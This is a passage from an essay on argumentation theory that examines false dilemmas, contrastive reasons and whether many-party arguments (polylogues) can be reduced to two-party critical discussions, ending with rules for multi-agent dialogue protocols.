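Trudy Govier's *More on Dichotomization* (2009) explains why "against *p*" contains so little information. People often treat contrary terms as contradictory, which she calls the Error of Contrariety. One of her examples is "safe" and "dangerous", because a thing can be neither. We can repair the error by choosing a cut-off. Doctors count adults with a body mass index of 30 or more as obese and all other adults as not obese, and a regulator could set a similar cut-off for risk.

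But then, Govier says, we commit the Error of Vacuity. Calling a store "not safe" tells us almost nothing about what it is, because the phrase covers both a store that just misses the regulator's limit and one that is certain to poison the river. If we try to say more by replacing "not safe" with "dangerous", we repeat the first error.

Govier admits that a division into two is sometimes enough. She served on a committee that tried to get more money for university subjects other than the sciences, and for that purpose the differences between music and management hardly mattered. A licensing decision is similar, because the regulator must either grant or refuse the application. Blair's three points of view are probably enough to describe who wants which outcome, but they aren't enough to work out what should happen to the waste after a refusal.

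### Two poles in an Egyptian election

A false dilemma presents two options as the only ones when there are others. Lewiński's main example comes from Egypt's first free presidential election, held in the spring of 2012, a year after an uprising ended Hosni Mubarak's thirty-year rule. Three candidates dominated the part of the debate he examines. Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood called himself the candidate of the revolution against a corrupt regime. Ahmed Shafiq, a former official of that regime, said he represented a civil state and stability, while the Brotherhood represented a sectarian state and chaos. Hamdeen Sabahy opposed both a return to Mubarak's system and Islamist dominance.

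| | Against the old regime | For the old regime |
|---|---|---|
| **Islamist** | Morsi | |
| **Secular** | Sabahy | Shafiq |

Morsi and Shafiq disagreed about two issues, and each argued as though voters had to accept both of his answers or both of his opponent's. This let each treat criticism of his opponent as support for himself. But Shafiq's warnings about a sectarian state were just as good a reason to vote for Sabahy, and so was what Morsi said about corruption.

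The philosopher Marcelo Dascal, in *Dichotomies and Types of Debate* (2008), calls this way of arguing *dichotomization*. The arguer stresses that two poles are incompatible, denies that there is anything between them, and treats both the division and the right choice as obvious. In the opposite strategy, *de-dichotomization*, the arguer shows that the poles are not strictly contradictory and develops an alternative to them. Dascal thinks dichotomization can sharpen an issue, so he doesn't consider it always bad. But he also thinks that very few of the oppositions people treat as dichotomies are strictly exclusive and exhaustive, so an arguer can nearly always de-dichotomize them.

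He saw this happen at a 2007 congress on controversies in neurology in Berlin. The organisers had given each session a yes/no question and a speaker for each answer. One question was whether to treat clinically isolated syndromes, which are first attacks of symptoms that may turn out to be multiple sclerosis. One speaker replied "Start early" and the other "Don't hurry." Both assumed that doctors would treat patients at some point, so the closed question of whether to treat became an open question of when.

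Dascal's definition refers to "intermediate alternatives", which suits the neurologists, because the possible times for starting treatment lie along a line. It fits Sabahy less well, because he was as secular as Shafiq and as opposed to the regime as Morsi, not halfway between them. Govier points out more generally that some differences are of kind and not of degree, and that picturing a range of cases along a line is a simplification. A mediator who looked for the midpoint between Morsi and Shafiq might have proposed a coalition of the Brotherhood and Mubarak's old officials, but Sabahy objected to both groups.

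### What is wrong with a false dilemma

Most people would agree that Morsi and Shafiq argued badly, but theorists disagree about what the fault is.

The argument can be written as "A or B; not A; therefore B". The inference is valid, so the fault must be in the premises. In Lewiński's summary, Tomić identifies two possible faults. The arguer may leave out an option, so that "A or B" should have been "A or B or C", or may list every option but leave out some of the consequences. Suppose a resident says that the town will suffer either way, because accepting the waste store risks a leak and refusing it means losing jobs. Accepting and refusing are the only options, but she has left out the good effects of each.

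This analysis correctly locates the mistake in the premise. It also leaves logicians with little more to say, because they study inferences and there is nothing wrong with this one. Cathal Woods, who commented on Lewiński's paper, was content with that result. He said that we check an argument's premises as well as its logic when we evaluate it, and that a false dilemma may just reflect the arguer's ignorance of another option. Lewiński (2013), in *Response to my commentator*, answers that checking premises is not argumentation theory's job. He can spot some fallacies in a nuclear physicist's paper, but he can hardly judge whether her specialised premises are complete. If Woods were right, the false dilemma would fall outside the theory, and Lewiński says that he "wouldn't welcome this".

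That is a reason to hope Woods is wrong, but not a reason to think so. Lewiński's own example gives him a better reply. Morsi and Shafiq knew about Sabahy, a prominent candidate in the same election, so whatever they did wrong, they didn't do it out of ignorance.

Pragma-dialecticians treat the false dilemma as misconduct. As van Eemeren and Grootendorst describe it, an arguer presents contrary options as contradictory, then concludes that one is correct because nobody can prove the other. They place this fault in the concluding stage of a discussion, along with treating a failed defence as proof of the opposite. Lewiński thinks it happens much earlier, in the confrontation stage, when positions first come up for discussion. That stage has a rule against preventing others from advancing standpoints, which he extends to all the parties in a polylogue and all their positions, including contrary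 ones.

The two accounts will usually condemn the same arguments, but they disagree about who has a complaint. On the pragma-dialectical account, Shafiq wrongs Morsi if he claims to have won merely because Morsi's defence failed. Morsi can't complain about the choice of options, because he accepted it too. On Lewiński's account, both men wrong Sabahy, and they do so before either claims to have won. Lewiński's account seems closer to what was objectionable about the debate. If we describe the debate as a discussion between Morsi and Shafiq, Sabahy has no role in which to object.

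Pragma-dialecticians can point out that their theory already allows disputes over contrary standpoints. Lewiński acknowledges this, but adds that two people who discuss only two of the possible contraries are still in a false dilemma. The word "prevent" weakens his own rule, though. Morsi and Shafiq argued as if Sabahy weren't there, but they didn't stop him from speaking, and a rule that protects his freedom to speak doesn't clearly forbid ignoring him. To fault them, Lewiński needs a duty to take other positions into account.

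### Reasons for one option rather than another

Lewiński and Aakhus (2023) later proposed such a duty in *Normative Evaluation of Polylogues*, a chapter of their book, as an instruction to "make a relevant expansion of a disagreement space". The disagreement space is everything in what the parties say or do that someone could question. C expands it by mentioning Air Canada, and Sabahy does so by offering a secular alternative to the old regime. For Lewiński and Aakhus, a polylogue is good when its participants have explored and debated all the relevant alternatives.

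The norm rests on contrastivism, a theory of what reasons are. We usually think of a reason as having two parts, a fact and the conclusion it supports. Contrastivists add a third, a set of alternatives called the contrast class. On their view, a fact *r* supports *p* rather than the alternatives in some set {*q*, *s*, *t*}, and it may fail to support *p* if we change the set.

The philosophers Scott Aikin and Alice Grosu (2025) give an example of this in a review of the book. At lunch, Arnold finds Alyssa with a tall iced glass of light brown liquid, a lemon wedge and a straw. The menu offers water, cola, hot tea and iced tea, so he has very good reason to think that she is drinking iced tea. If the menu also offered Long Island Iced Tea, a strong cocktail that looks just like iced tea but contains no tea, Arnold could no longer tell from the drink's appearance which of the two she had.

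Contrastivism explains the travellers' case neatly. The 14-hour flight time is a reason to buy the British ticket rather than the American one, but it was never a reason to buy it rather than Air Canada's. Contrastivism also fits Dascal's account of a quarrel between Isaac Newton and Robert Hooke. Newton held that his prism experiment proved his theory of light and ruled out all others. Hooke accepted the observations but said that his own hypothesis fitted them equally well. A contrastivist would say that Newton had reasons to prefer his theory to some of its rivals, and that Hooke was asking whether Newton had any reason to prefer it to Hooke's hypothesis.

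Lewiński and Aakhus derive a heavy obligation from this theory. An arguer must defend the "contrastive bestness" of her position by showing that it is better than the incompatible alternatives. In an abstract for the *Permanent Seminar* of ArgLab, a research group in Lisbon, Lewiński adds that defending *p* rather than not-*p* is only a very special case of defending a position against incompatible ones.

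A closed question, such as whether the British flight is the best, is a special case, but it can be the most demanding one. "The British flight is not the best" is true if any other flight is better, so someone who disputes it has to defend the British flight against every other flight. If the question is only which of three flights to take, she has to defend it against just two. A careful opponent in a two-party debate could therefore bring up Air Canada without wanting to fly with it. This helps Blair a little, because a closed question doesn't force anyone to ignore the alternatives, although it makes them easier to ignore when neither side has an interest in mentioning them.

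### Colin and the word "relevant"

Aikin and Grosu think contrastivism is useful for interpreting arguments among many parties but doubt that it is right as a theory of reasoning. In one of their objections, Colin comes home late and wakes Marjorie while getting ready for bed. She sees him brushing his teeth and the clock showing 2 a.m. Her evidence rules out the obvious alternatives, which are that he woke her earlier or that the cat woke her, early or late. The next morning Colin asks whether she might have dreamed it.

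What Marjorie saw can't rule that out, since she could have seen the same things in a dream. If a reason has to eliminate every alternative, and anyone may add alternatives, then Colin has defeated a good reason just by asking a question. Aikin and Grosu say this gives him far too much power and makes reasons "exceedingly fragile". Under the same rule, a critic could defeat any safety claim by imagining one more way for the system to fail.

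Lewiński and Aakhus ask only for a *relevant* expansion, so they can refuse Colin's suggestion if they explain why it is irrelevant. One possible test is whether anybody defends the alternative. Lewiński defines a position as an answer that somebody states, and anyone who states one can be asked for reasons. Colin hasn't said that Marjorie was dreaming. If he does, she can ask him why he thinks so, and he will probably have no reason to give. The test works well against idle doubts, but it can exclude a good alternative that has no defender, especially if the people who would favour it weren't invited. It can also admit a bad one, because a stubborn person can defend almost anything.

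Another test is the setting, which Lewiński and Aakhus say helps to determine which contrasts are adequate. Arnold could rely on the menu, and Egyptian voters on the ballot paper. In the run-off that June, the ballot listed only Morsi and Shafiq, so at that point it was fair to compare just those two. This seems to be what Aikin and Grosu want when they suggest that reasons from outside the contrast must fix its bounds. But someone has to choose which options are listed. If the company draws up the agenda for a hearing and puts two sites on it, and the agenda determines what is relevant, then nobody can use the norm to criticise the agenda.

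Marjorie would probably look for evidence. If Colin's toothbrush was still wet when she got up at three, she has a reason to dismiss the dream that doesn't depend on who defends it or on any agenda. This is the most sensible of the three tests, but it brings back Woods's point. Judging whether a list of options is complete enough takes some knowledge of the subject, which a theory of argument can't supply. In 1975 the communication scholar Wayne Brockriede wrote that people who argue need some choice but not too much. Lewiński agrees and leaves open where to draw the line. So the norm is good advice to the parties, who can ask one another what is missing, but much less useful to an analyst who wants to judge arguments about waste stores without studying the subject.

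### The last option left

Aikin and Grosu's other objection begins with a quiz question. Is the Yukon's capital New York City, Amsterdam, São Paulo or Whitehorse? Most people outside Canada have no positive reason to pick Whitehorse, but they know the other three are wrong. On the contrastivist view, their reasons against those three seem to count as a reason for Whitehorse. Aikin and Grosu find this implausible unless we have an independent reason to think the list is a good one.

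A contrastivist can reply that the reader has reason to believe "Whitehorse rather than New York City, Amsterdam or São Paulo" and nothing stronger. She could drop the words after "rather than" only if she trusted the person who set the quiz. We can also use the word "relevant" to object when somebody pads the list with hopeless options, as a company might do by comparing its preferred site with three unsuitable ones.

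Sometimes it is enough to show that an option is the best one available. Travellers who have to get to Windsor should take the best flight, even if every flight is slow. A safety claim requires more, because it says that a system is *acceptably* safe, and a system can be better than all its rivals without being acceptable. A company that shows that its site is the best of four has given a good answer to where a waste store should go, if there must be one, but it hasn't shown that the store won't leak. Similarly, residents who prove that the store would be unsafe haven't shown that the waste is safer where it is now.

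## Whether an argument among many can be divided into pairs

A company that wants to bury nuclear waste near a town may face one resident who would bury it elsewhere and another who would leave it where it is. An analyst with a two-party model can merge the parties into two camps by treating the residents as a single opponent of the plan, or she can split the discussion into pairs and study the company's argument with each resident separately. Lewiński and Aakhus (2014), in *Argumentative Polylogues in a Dialectical Framework*, identify these as the two basic methods for fitting a polylogue to the older model.

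If either method always works, "polylogue" is a useful word for describing conversations, but we don't need new standards to judge the arguments in them. Lewiński and Aakhus think both methods have advantages but neither is good enough.

### Five members and three candidates

One of their examples is an academic committee that has to choose the researcher of the year. Suppose it has five members and three candidates. Ana and Bruno want the chemist, Carla and David want the historian, and Elena wants the economist.

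We can merge them by asking whether the chemist should win. Ana and Bruno say yes, and the other three become what Lewiński calls a collective antagonist. People in groups often do team up and build a case together, and Lewiński cites research from the 1980s that called this "tag-team" argument. He had already studied joint criticism in informal online discussions in *The Collective Antagonist* (2010). If ten readers each find a different weak point in a comment, and none of them defends a rival view, we lose little by treating them as one thorough critic.

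Carla and Elena are harder to merge. Suppose Carla says that the chemist's work is too specialised to interest anyone outside chemistry, while Elena says that the chemist spends too much time writing for the public. The merged opponent would seem confused, and Ana could complain that her critics don't know what they want. But each critic does know what she wants, and the contradiction appears only because we gave both objections to the same imaginary person.

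Merging also requires everyone to belong to a camp. Blair points out that a member of a deliberating group may properly argue both for and against a proposal to help the group test it, even if he has already made up his mind. If Bruno lists the chemist's weaknesses as well as her strengths, he hasn't contradicted himself or joined Carla's camp.

In *Toward Polylogical Analysis Of Argumentation*, Aakhus and Lewiński concede that one can divide nearly any public dispute, including the one about oil trains, into a side for and a side against. They object that this division is too abstract to explain why each player chose its particular arguments. They similarly object that van Eemeren's reading of Shell's advertorial merged the campaigners and the public into one role.

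Splitting the argument into pairs avoids these problems. The committee's three parties form three pairs: chemist against historian, chemist against economist, and historian against economist. The five individual members form ten pairs, but two of those pairs want the same candidate, which leaves eight. Carla's objection now belongs to her discussion with Ana, and Elena's belongs to a different discussion.

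But suppose the chemist has published 60 papers, the historian 15 and the economist 90. Ana tells Carla that the prize should go to whoever has published more. She tells Elena that the number of papers hardly matters and that the committee should look at their quality. An analyst who examines only one of these discussions may find nothing wrong with Ana's argument, but anyone who heard both will notice that she changed her standard to suit her candidate.

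### A budget attacked from two directions

Lewiński's 2011 paper follows a longer example move by move. A European country is close to bankruptcy, and its minority, centre-left government needs support for an austerity budget. Parties on the left want fewer cuts to the public sector and higher taxes, especially for the rich. A centre-right party wants more cuts and smaller tax rises. The government can pass the budget if the centre-right party merely abstains.

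The discussion has ten turns, and the government takes the odd-numbered ones. It begins by saying that the budget is good because it introduces austerity measures. In turn 2, the left questions the step from premise to conclusion by asking why austerity should make a budget good, and the right questions the premise by asking whether this budget really contains any. In turn 3, the government tells the left that hard times require austerity and tells the right that the budget includes both public-sector cuts and tax increases. So far, we could split the debate into two discussions without losing anything.

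In turn 4, the left accepts the need for austerity but asks why it should take this form, and the right says there are too few job cuts. In turn 5, the government gives both the same answer, that its budget strikes the best balance between job cuts and tax increases. Both opponents ask in turn 6 whether this balance is the best, and in turn 7 the government replies that it consulted all the experts. In turns 5 to 7 the government seems to face a single opponent, so an analyst could merge the left and the right.

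The left and the right separate again in turn 8, when the left cites experts who say the budget contains too many cuts and too few tax increases, and the right cites experts who say the reverse. The government has to choose its reply carefully. It tells the right that all public workers will take a 5% pay cut and that VAT, a sales tax, will go up only slightly. It could also tell the left that the cuts are small and the VAT rise is big enough, or it could leave the left without an answer. The right then abstains, and the left votes no.

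Lewiński finds a difficulty with each way of treating turn 9:

| What the government does | In its discussion with the left | In its discussion with the right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only the right | It evades an objection | It gives a relevant and successful answer |
| Answers only the right, and we count this as its answer to the left too | The left wins by quoting the government's own words about cuts | It gives a relevant and successful answer |
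| Answers each separately | It plays down the cuts | It plays up the cuts, and risks inconsistency |

He concludes that the same argument can be both reasonable and fallacious, depending on which pair we examine. He also describes a strategy in which a speaker argues badly against one opponent to argue well against another. The two-party model can describe a speaker's strategy within each discussion, but not a strategy that sacrifices one discussion for the other.

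The paradox is weaker than it seems. "Relevant" is short for "relevant to some objection", and a reply can answer one objection without answering another. The government's remark about pay cuts is a good reply to the right, but the government is at fault for saying nothing to the left. These judgments don't contradict each other, because one is about a remark and the other is about an omission.

The government can also answer both opponents without contradicting itself. A 5% pay cut could be small enough for workers to bear and large enough to reassure the country's lenders. The government would be inconsistent if it told the left that nobody would notice the cuts and told the right that everybody would. It needs to defend the balance it asserted in turn 5 by explaining why the cuts are neither larger nor smaller, so each opponent will hear reasons meant partly for the other.

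Merging the left and the right into one opponent would give the government a worse way to avoid their criticism. That opponent would be saying that the budget cuts both too much and too little, so the government could dismiss it as incoherent. But the two complaints are contraries, which means that one of them may still be right even though both can't be.

### Do pairs contain every constraint?

The underlying disagreement is older than the budget example. Daniel Bonevac, a formal logician, criticised pragma-dialectics in a paper for a March 2002 conference on argumentation and the resolution of issues at the University of Texas at Austin. The journal *Argumentation* published papers from the conference the following year. According to Houtlosser's summary in *Bibliografie argumentatietheorie 2003*, Bonevac argued that the ideal model falls short because a discussant in real life may want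 to convince several opponents, or even a whole audience.

Bonevac's example was Bill Clinton, who as president often had to argue against Republicans and members of his own Democratic party at once. Bonevac called this manoeuvring "by triangulation", because Clinton was criticising two opponents while appealing to voters who stood between them. Bonevac held that the constraints on someone in this position are not simply the sum of the constraints on each dispute.

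We can state one such constraint exactly. Let *S*₁ be the set of statements that Ana accepts in her discussion with Carla, and *S*₂ the set that she accepts in her discussion with Elena. If we judge the discussions separately, we require that

*S*₁ is consistent, and *S*₂ is consistent.

We don't require that

*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ is consistent.

*S*₁ contains "the number of papers decides who should win", and *S*₂ contains "the number of papers does not decide who should win". Each set is consistent, but their union is not. Bonevac is therefore right about the logic, since studying each set separately, however closely, will not reveal that the two are inconsistent together.

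Agnès van Rees, a pragma-dialectician, replied to him in the same issue. She agreed that the important question was whether we can fruitfully treat a discussion among many parties as several two-party exchanges, and she answered yes. She said pragma-dialecticians already recognise that an arguer may address several opponents with one argument. Francisca Snoeck Henkemans had built this into the theory's account of complex argumentation, in which several reasons support one standpoint. In a second paper in that issue, van Rees analysed two problem-solving discussions. According to Houtlosser, she argued that the ideal model gives an analyst a good starting point for judging how far the participants achieved their own goals.

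That is evidence that the model is useful for studying discussions even when people begin with an open problem. But it could still omit a standard that the participants ought to meet.

Lewiński answers van Rees by asking what "several opponents" means in her reply. If the opponents all belong to one discussion, they form one collective antagonist, and there are no pairs to separate. If each belongs to a different discussion with its own starting points, there is no reason within pragma-dialectics to require the arguer to be consistent across them, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser explicitly say the arguer need not be. Their rule makes sense for discussions that really are separate, since a lawyer who argues for a landlord one year and a tenant the next has done nothing wrong.

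Political opponents, however, usually share one public debate. The left hears what the government tells the right, and can fairly object if the government tells the two sides inconsistent things. A theory on which that objection is invalid seems to divide the debate in the wrong place. Van Rees could accept this and still divide the debate into pairs if she added a rule requiring consistency between them. Her reply, as Lewiński quotes it, is compatible with such a rule.

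### Blair's replies

In his commentary on Lewiński's paper, Blair questions whether the budget debate is an argument among three parties. He suggests that the government may have chosen to argue only with the right. The left would then be an onlooker, like someone shouting advice at two chess players, and neither the government nor the right would owe it an answer.

This fits Lewiński's first, brief description of the case, in which the government picks the opponent whose votes it needs, but it fits the ten turns less well. The government answers the left in turns 3, 5 and 7, and stops only when the left makes an objection that would be awkward to answer in front of the right. By replying three times, the government has accepted the left as an opponent, so stopping then looks more like evasion than like never having entered an argument with the left.

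The government also offers its budget to the whole parliament, and the law will apply to people who voted for the left. That seems a good reason to answer the left even if its votes don't matter. Blair observes that speakers choose whom to address partly according to how the group decides. Under majority rule, they may try to persuade only enough people to win, while a group that decides by consensus can't leave anyone out. This explains why the government ignores the left but doesn't justify doing so, because the left's objection would be no better if the country changed its voting rules.

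Blair's other main objection is that parties in this position mostly bargain. He describes how Canada's recent minority government often won the support of two of the three opposition parties. A bill might have four measures, A, B, C and D. The first party likes A and B but dislikes C and D, and the second likes B and D but dislikes A and C. The government tells the first party that it is better to get A and B without an election than to block C and D and cause one. It makes a similar case to the second party. Before that, it has probably asked each party what it wants in return for its support. One says it can support the bill only if the government adds A, and the government offers part of A.

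Pairs work well here because each reason appeals to what one party wants. "You will get D" is a reason for the second party to support the bill, even though the first party dislikes D. A party can also accept the deal without agreeing that the bill is good. By contrast, Lewiński introduces his example as one in which the government claims that its budget is good, and the right is supposed to abstain because it found the arguments strong, not because it received concessions.

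Blair may be right that this seldom happens in parliaments. He complains that Lewiński relies on invented examples instead of historical ones, and we can't learn from the budget debate how often real governments face the problem. But we can still see from it that the two-party rules give poor guidance when the problem does arise. Blair himself expects real arguments among many parties in other settings, such as a meeting of law partners dividing the year's profits or a university department reforming its curriculum.

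Blair agrees with Bonevac about consistency. He says that a speaker may address different arguments to different parts of a group as long as the arguments are consistent, and that inconsistent ones would be a sign of bad faith. So he already accepts a constraint that applies across the pairs.

He also notices a merit that an analyst could miss by examining the arguments one at a time. Suppose a senior law partner proposes a division of profits that gives something to every partner and asks every partner to give something up. The others may admire the proposal for being even-handed. A list of what she says to each partner would show the small benefits and sacrifices, but not that she has distributed them fairly. Blair thinks an analyst who wanted to lay this out as a dialogue would need "a sort of mega-profile" covering all the exchanges together. He offers this as a suggestion, not a concession,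 but it supports Lewiński's case better than the alleged paradox about the budget does.

### Why a trial divides so neatly

The best example of successfully dividing an argument into pairs comes from law. In a 1999 book on legal argumentation, Eveline Feteris analysed court proceedings as two simultaneous critical discussions, one between the prosecution and the judge and one between the defence and the judge. This analysis includes the judge, unlike a simple model of accuser against accused. It also explains why a prosecutor can succeed without persuading the defence.

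Lewiński accepts the analysis but thinks a trial is a special case, because the court's rules impose the division and the question of guilt has only two answers.

The division also works because the judge takes part in both discussions. If the prosecutor admits to her that a witness was drunk, she can remember this while she listens to the defence. She has no stake in hiding the admission, and her job requires her to use everything she has heard from both sides. Feteris's pairs don't have to contain every constraint, because the judge can apply the missing ones.

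In the budget debate, only the government takes part in both discussions. It has good reason to keep them apart, since what it tells the right will upset the left. If neither side could hear the government's discussion with the other, only the government would know whether it had been consistent. The public can do part of a judge's work in a debate like this, but unlike a judge, voters don't have to attend every session or give reasons for their decision.

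### The right words and the wrong opponent

A straw man is a misrepresentation of somebody's position that makes it easier to refute. Lewiński gives the example of a student who says that many chapters of her thesis are finished. Her supervisor misrepresents this as a claim that everything is done, and asks why she doesn't submit the thesis tomorrow.

Lewiński also describes a version in which the arguer quotes accurately but attributes the words to the wrong person. In his made-up exchange among the three Egyptian candidates, Morsi says that the people want a new Islamic order. Shafiq warns that if the revolution continues, Egypt will become a second Iran. Sabahy, the secular opponent of the old regime, objects that removing Mubarak's people would not necessarily lead to an Islamic republic, and that such a republic would be unwelcome. Shafiq calls this bizarre, claiming that Sabahy was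 just saying that Egyptians want an Islamic order. Sabahy has to point out that it was Morsi who said so.

Lewiński calls this a *collateral straw man*. Shafiq has attributed Morsi's commitment to Sabahy, which makes Sabahy look inconsistent. He hasn't invented or distorted a position, since Morsi, also his opponent, did say those words. The trick can work because Morsi and Sabahy both oppose the old regime, and a listener who thinks of them as "the revolution" may not remember which of them said what.

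The two-party model can detect the fallacy if we split the discussion into pairs. Pragma-dialecticians have a rule against attacking a standpoint the other party hasn't put forward, and in the discussion between Shafiq and Sabahy, Sabahy never called for an Islamic order. Lewiński admits that this makes the fallacy easy to recognise. But he says a two-party account would still leave out how the fallacy happens and why it may work, because it would treat Morsi's position as though Shafiq had made it up. In his reply to Cathal Woods, Lewiński says more generally that we want a theory to explain consistently why a straw man is a fallacy, since everybody already knows that it is one.

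Merging parties into one camp works much worse. Suppose an analyst groups Morsi and Sabahy as "opponents of the regime" and keeps a single record for both. The record then contains both the claim that Egypt should have an Islamic order and the claim that it should not. This makes Shafiq's charge of inconsistency look correct, so the analyst will approve of an argument she should condemn.

This is a risk even for people who don't follow any theory. Blair notes that someone speaking to a group may treat it as a "collective person" who holds all its members' commitments. That can help her plan a speech that answers each member's concerns. It becomes unfair if she later holds one member to what another has accepted. A company does this if it tells a resident who worries about groundwater that she can't be serious about safety, because "you people" also want to leave the waste in an old shed.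 Perhaps her neighbour said that, and she disagrees with him.

Charles Hamblin avoided the problem by limiting the number of speakers. Lewiński quotes him as saying that, in dialogues between two people, we needn't consider whether a speaker directs a remark at one person rather than another. The listener is the only possible target, but when a third person joins, someone has to keep track of whom each remark is directed at.

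### Pairs with a public record

A defender of the two-party model could try to meet these objections by adding a single public record for each party. She would still divide the discussion into pairs, but a party's record would contain everything it had accepted in any of its pairs, and every other party could use that record against it. Records would be kept for parties, not camps, and if members of a party made different cases, each member would need a separate record.

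Giving each speaker one record solves much of the problem. Ana's two claims about the number of papers now appear on the same record, so either Carla or Elena can object to them. Shafiq can't attribute Morsi's words to Sabahy, because the two have separate records. When the three travellers are choosing a flight, the second traveller's premise about faster flights goes on his record. The third can then use it to defeat him, so we can describe the whole argument as two short disputes after all.

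The public record even covers cases in which two critics succeed together although neither could succeed alone. Suppose one resident gets the waste company to admit that the store is safe only if it stays dry. In a separate discussion, a geologist gets it to admit that water enters the rock every spring. The company's admissions are

*S*₁ = {if water gets in, the store is not safe}
*S*₂ = {water gets in}.

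Neither set refutes the company's safety claim by itself, but the two together do. If we had judged each discussion separately, we would have found no refutation in either. With a public record, the resident, the geologist or anyone else can put the two admissions together.

The rule needs one refinement, because people often argue from premises they don't share. The government might tell the left, "You believe that the state should protect hospitals, and this budget does." It hasn't accepted the left's view of the state by saying this, so it doesn't contradict itself if it later appeals to the right's belief in a small public sector. The record should show that the government argued from someone else's premise. If it lists such premises as the speaker's own commitments, almost anyone who tries to persuade two different groups will look like a hypocrite.

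Richard Sylvan's work on polylogue suggests why such premises matter. He thought that a polylogue could include smaller dialogues in different languages, as long as each pair that communicated had something in common. Lewiński builds on this by distinguishing *global* common ground, shared by all participants, from *local* common ground, shared by only some. A party can legitimately argue from local common ground, and so may give different opponents different reasons. But because its statements are on the public record, it cannot sincerely assert something to one opponent and deny it to another.

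With this refinement, the proposal meets Bonevac's objection about consistency, but it doesn't cover everything a party has to do when it faces several opponents.

The first gap concerns the duty to answer. In a two-party discussion, a protagonist who doesn't respond to a challenge has usually failed to meet the burden of proof. If we apply that rule separately to every pair, it can become impossible to follow. If forty residents each raise three objections, the company would need ten hours to answer all 120 at five minutes each, and the hearing may last only one afternoon. We can see from a record which objections are still unanswered, but not which ones the company should have answered first or whether it was reasonable to leave out the rest.

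The obvious remedy is to group objections that are the same, so that one reply can answer thirty people. This is a sensible way to merge them, since it leaves the residents' other commitments alone. But the company shouldn't decide alone which objections are the same, because it could group a hard objection with several easy ones and then answer only the easy ones. So the parties need rules for grouping objections, ordering replies and deciding who may speak for whom. A two-party discussion doesn't need a rule for choosing among opponents, and Lewiński includes the order of replies among the rules that a model of polylogue might have to change.

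Some reasons also depend on what several people do together. One law partner may have good reason to accept a smaller share of the profits if all the others do too. If the senior partner persuades them one by one, the first can't yet know whether the others will accept. She might promise to accept if the rest do, and the others might promise the same, but each promise would be reasonable only as part of the set. Blair could call this bargaining, and sometimes it is. But "everyone is making a similar sacrifice" can also be a sincere argument that a proposal is fair, and whether it is true depends on what all the partners do.

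Finally, even if we judge every pair correctly, we may not know who has won the whole argument. In the budget debate, the left could defeat the government, the government could defeat the right, and the right could defeat the left.

Van Rees is right that pairs are often useful for studying an argument among many parties, especially for working out who is answering whom. But an analyst who adds public records and rules for choosing among objections is no longer judging each pair by itself. Her approach is close to what Lewiński asked for in 2013, when he said that a model of polylogue should be a "friendly extension" of the existing models and not a replacement for them.

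## Rules for dialogues with three or more players

An analyst who divides a many-party argument into pairs has to add rules about who replies to whom and in what order. People at a meeting usually settle this with a glance or a raised hand. Computer programs can't, so researchers who build programs that argue with each other have to write the rules down. Their work is a good test of two assumptions of the two-party model, that each move answers one opponent and that the players share premises and a record.

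### From two players to three

A dialogue protocol is a set of rules for a conversation, treated as a game in which speaking is a move. *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009) lists what a protocol's designer has to specify, including how the dialogue starts, which moves players can make, how each move affects their commitment records, who speaks next and when the dialogue ends. Most of these rules are easy to choose when there are only two players.

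| Rule | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both must be present | Some may join later |
| Permitted moves | A player replies to the other | A player may reply to any of the others, or repeat an ally's point |
| Next speaker | The other player | Somebody has to choose |
| Commitments | Each can hold the other to a concession | It must be clear who else can use a concession, and whether it binds allies |
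| End | One gives way or walks out | It must be clear whose agreement counts |

In 2003, Dignum and Vreeswijk worked through many of these changes in *Towards a Test Bed for Multi-Party Dialogues*. They point out that a large conversation avoids the difficulties if one program broadcasts a request and all the others reply only to that program, because this is the same as several two-party dialogues running side by side. The difficulties begin when the others can also answer each other. In one example, a program that sells flights and a program that books hotels negotiate the dates of a holiday directly. The customer's program listens, and intervenes only if the price gets too high or the dates move too far from its preferred ones.

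Turn-taking is the most obvious problem. Prakken's general definition specifies which players may move next at each point in a dialogue. With two players, normally only one may move, but with three, two may be allowed to, and each can then wait for the other because the definition doesn't require either of them to move.

Many older protocols also require each player to respond to the opponent's last move before doing anything else. Dignum and Vreeswijk observe that this forces the two players to finish each line of argument before starting another. In an online discussion, by contrast, people can go back to a message from days earlier.

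Dignum and Vreeswijk therefore proposed a test bed, a simple program in which researchers could change the rules and see how the dialogue changed. Three agents take turns posting messages to a public forum, and the dialogue stops after seven rounds, or 21 turns. An agent can question or support any earlier message. The agents never lie, never ask for what they could work out themselves, and accept a claim only if they can trace it back to something they already believe.

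This first version leaves out most of the listed problems. Agents don't join or leave, none has a special role, and messages have no addressee, so no particular agent has to answer a question. This is harmless among agents who volunteer everything they know, but a company defending a waste store is unlikely to do that.

The test bed could still help with Dignum and Vreeswijk's question of whether the protocol for a joint inquiry will always produce the answer when the players' combined knowledge is enough to find it. The resident and the geologist would depend on this, because they could refute the waste company's safety claim only by combining what each had learned.

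### Who has to answer a challenge

In a dialogue between two players, it is clear who must answer a question. When Olga asks Paul why his car is safe, Paul has to answer. With three or more players, the rules need to specify who answers. If Ana and Bruno both want the chemist to win the prize and Carla asks why, a protocol could require an answer from the one she addressed, from both, or from either.

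When Ana and Bruno are challenged on a position they share, letting either answer for both avoids repetition, but it can let Bruno keep the position without giving a reason he accepts. Suppose Ana answers that the chemist has published the most papers, and Bruno thinks that counting papers is silly. A better rule would count Ana's answer for Bruno only if he is willing to have her reasons on his own record.

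The same answer can also satisfy Carla and leave Elena unconvinced. So we can't describe the burden of proof for a claim as simply met or unmet. We need to know whether each person who holds the claim has answered each person who challenges it. If *m* people hold it and *k* people challenge it, there are up to

*m* × *k*

duties to keep track of, which makes six if Ana and Bruno face Carla, David and Elena. One good answer may discharge all six. McBurney and Parsons describe a rule on which a question commits the person asked to respond, and the commitment stays open until they do. With several challengers, the designer also has to decide who can close it. If the company could close it alone, or if a majority of the audience could, Elena might lose her right to an answer because other people were easier to please.

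Concessions are simpler. Under the usual rules, a concession goes on the record of the person who makes it. Suppose two residents, Ruth and Sam, oppose a waste store, and Sam concedes that cracks in the surrounding clay would be harmless. Ruth hasn't conceded this, even though she is on his side. If the record is public, anyone, including the company, can hold Sam to his concession. A designer might want a weaker move for points he grants only for the sake of argument. McBurney and Parsons mention something similar for claims, where a speaker may *propose* a statement and so commit herself less than if she asserted it.

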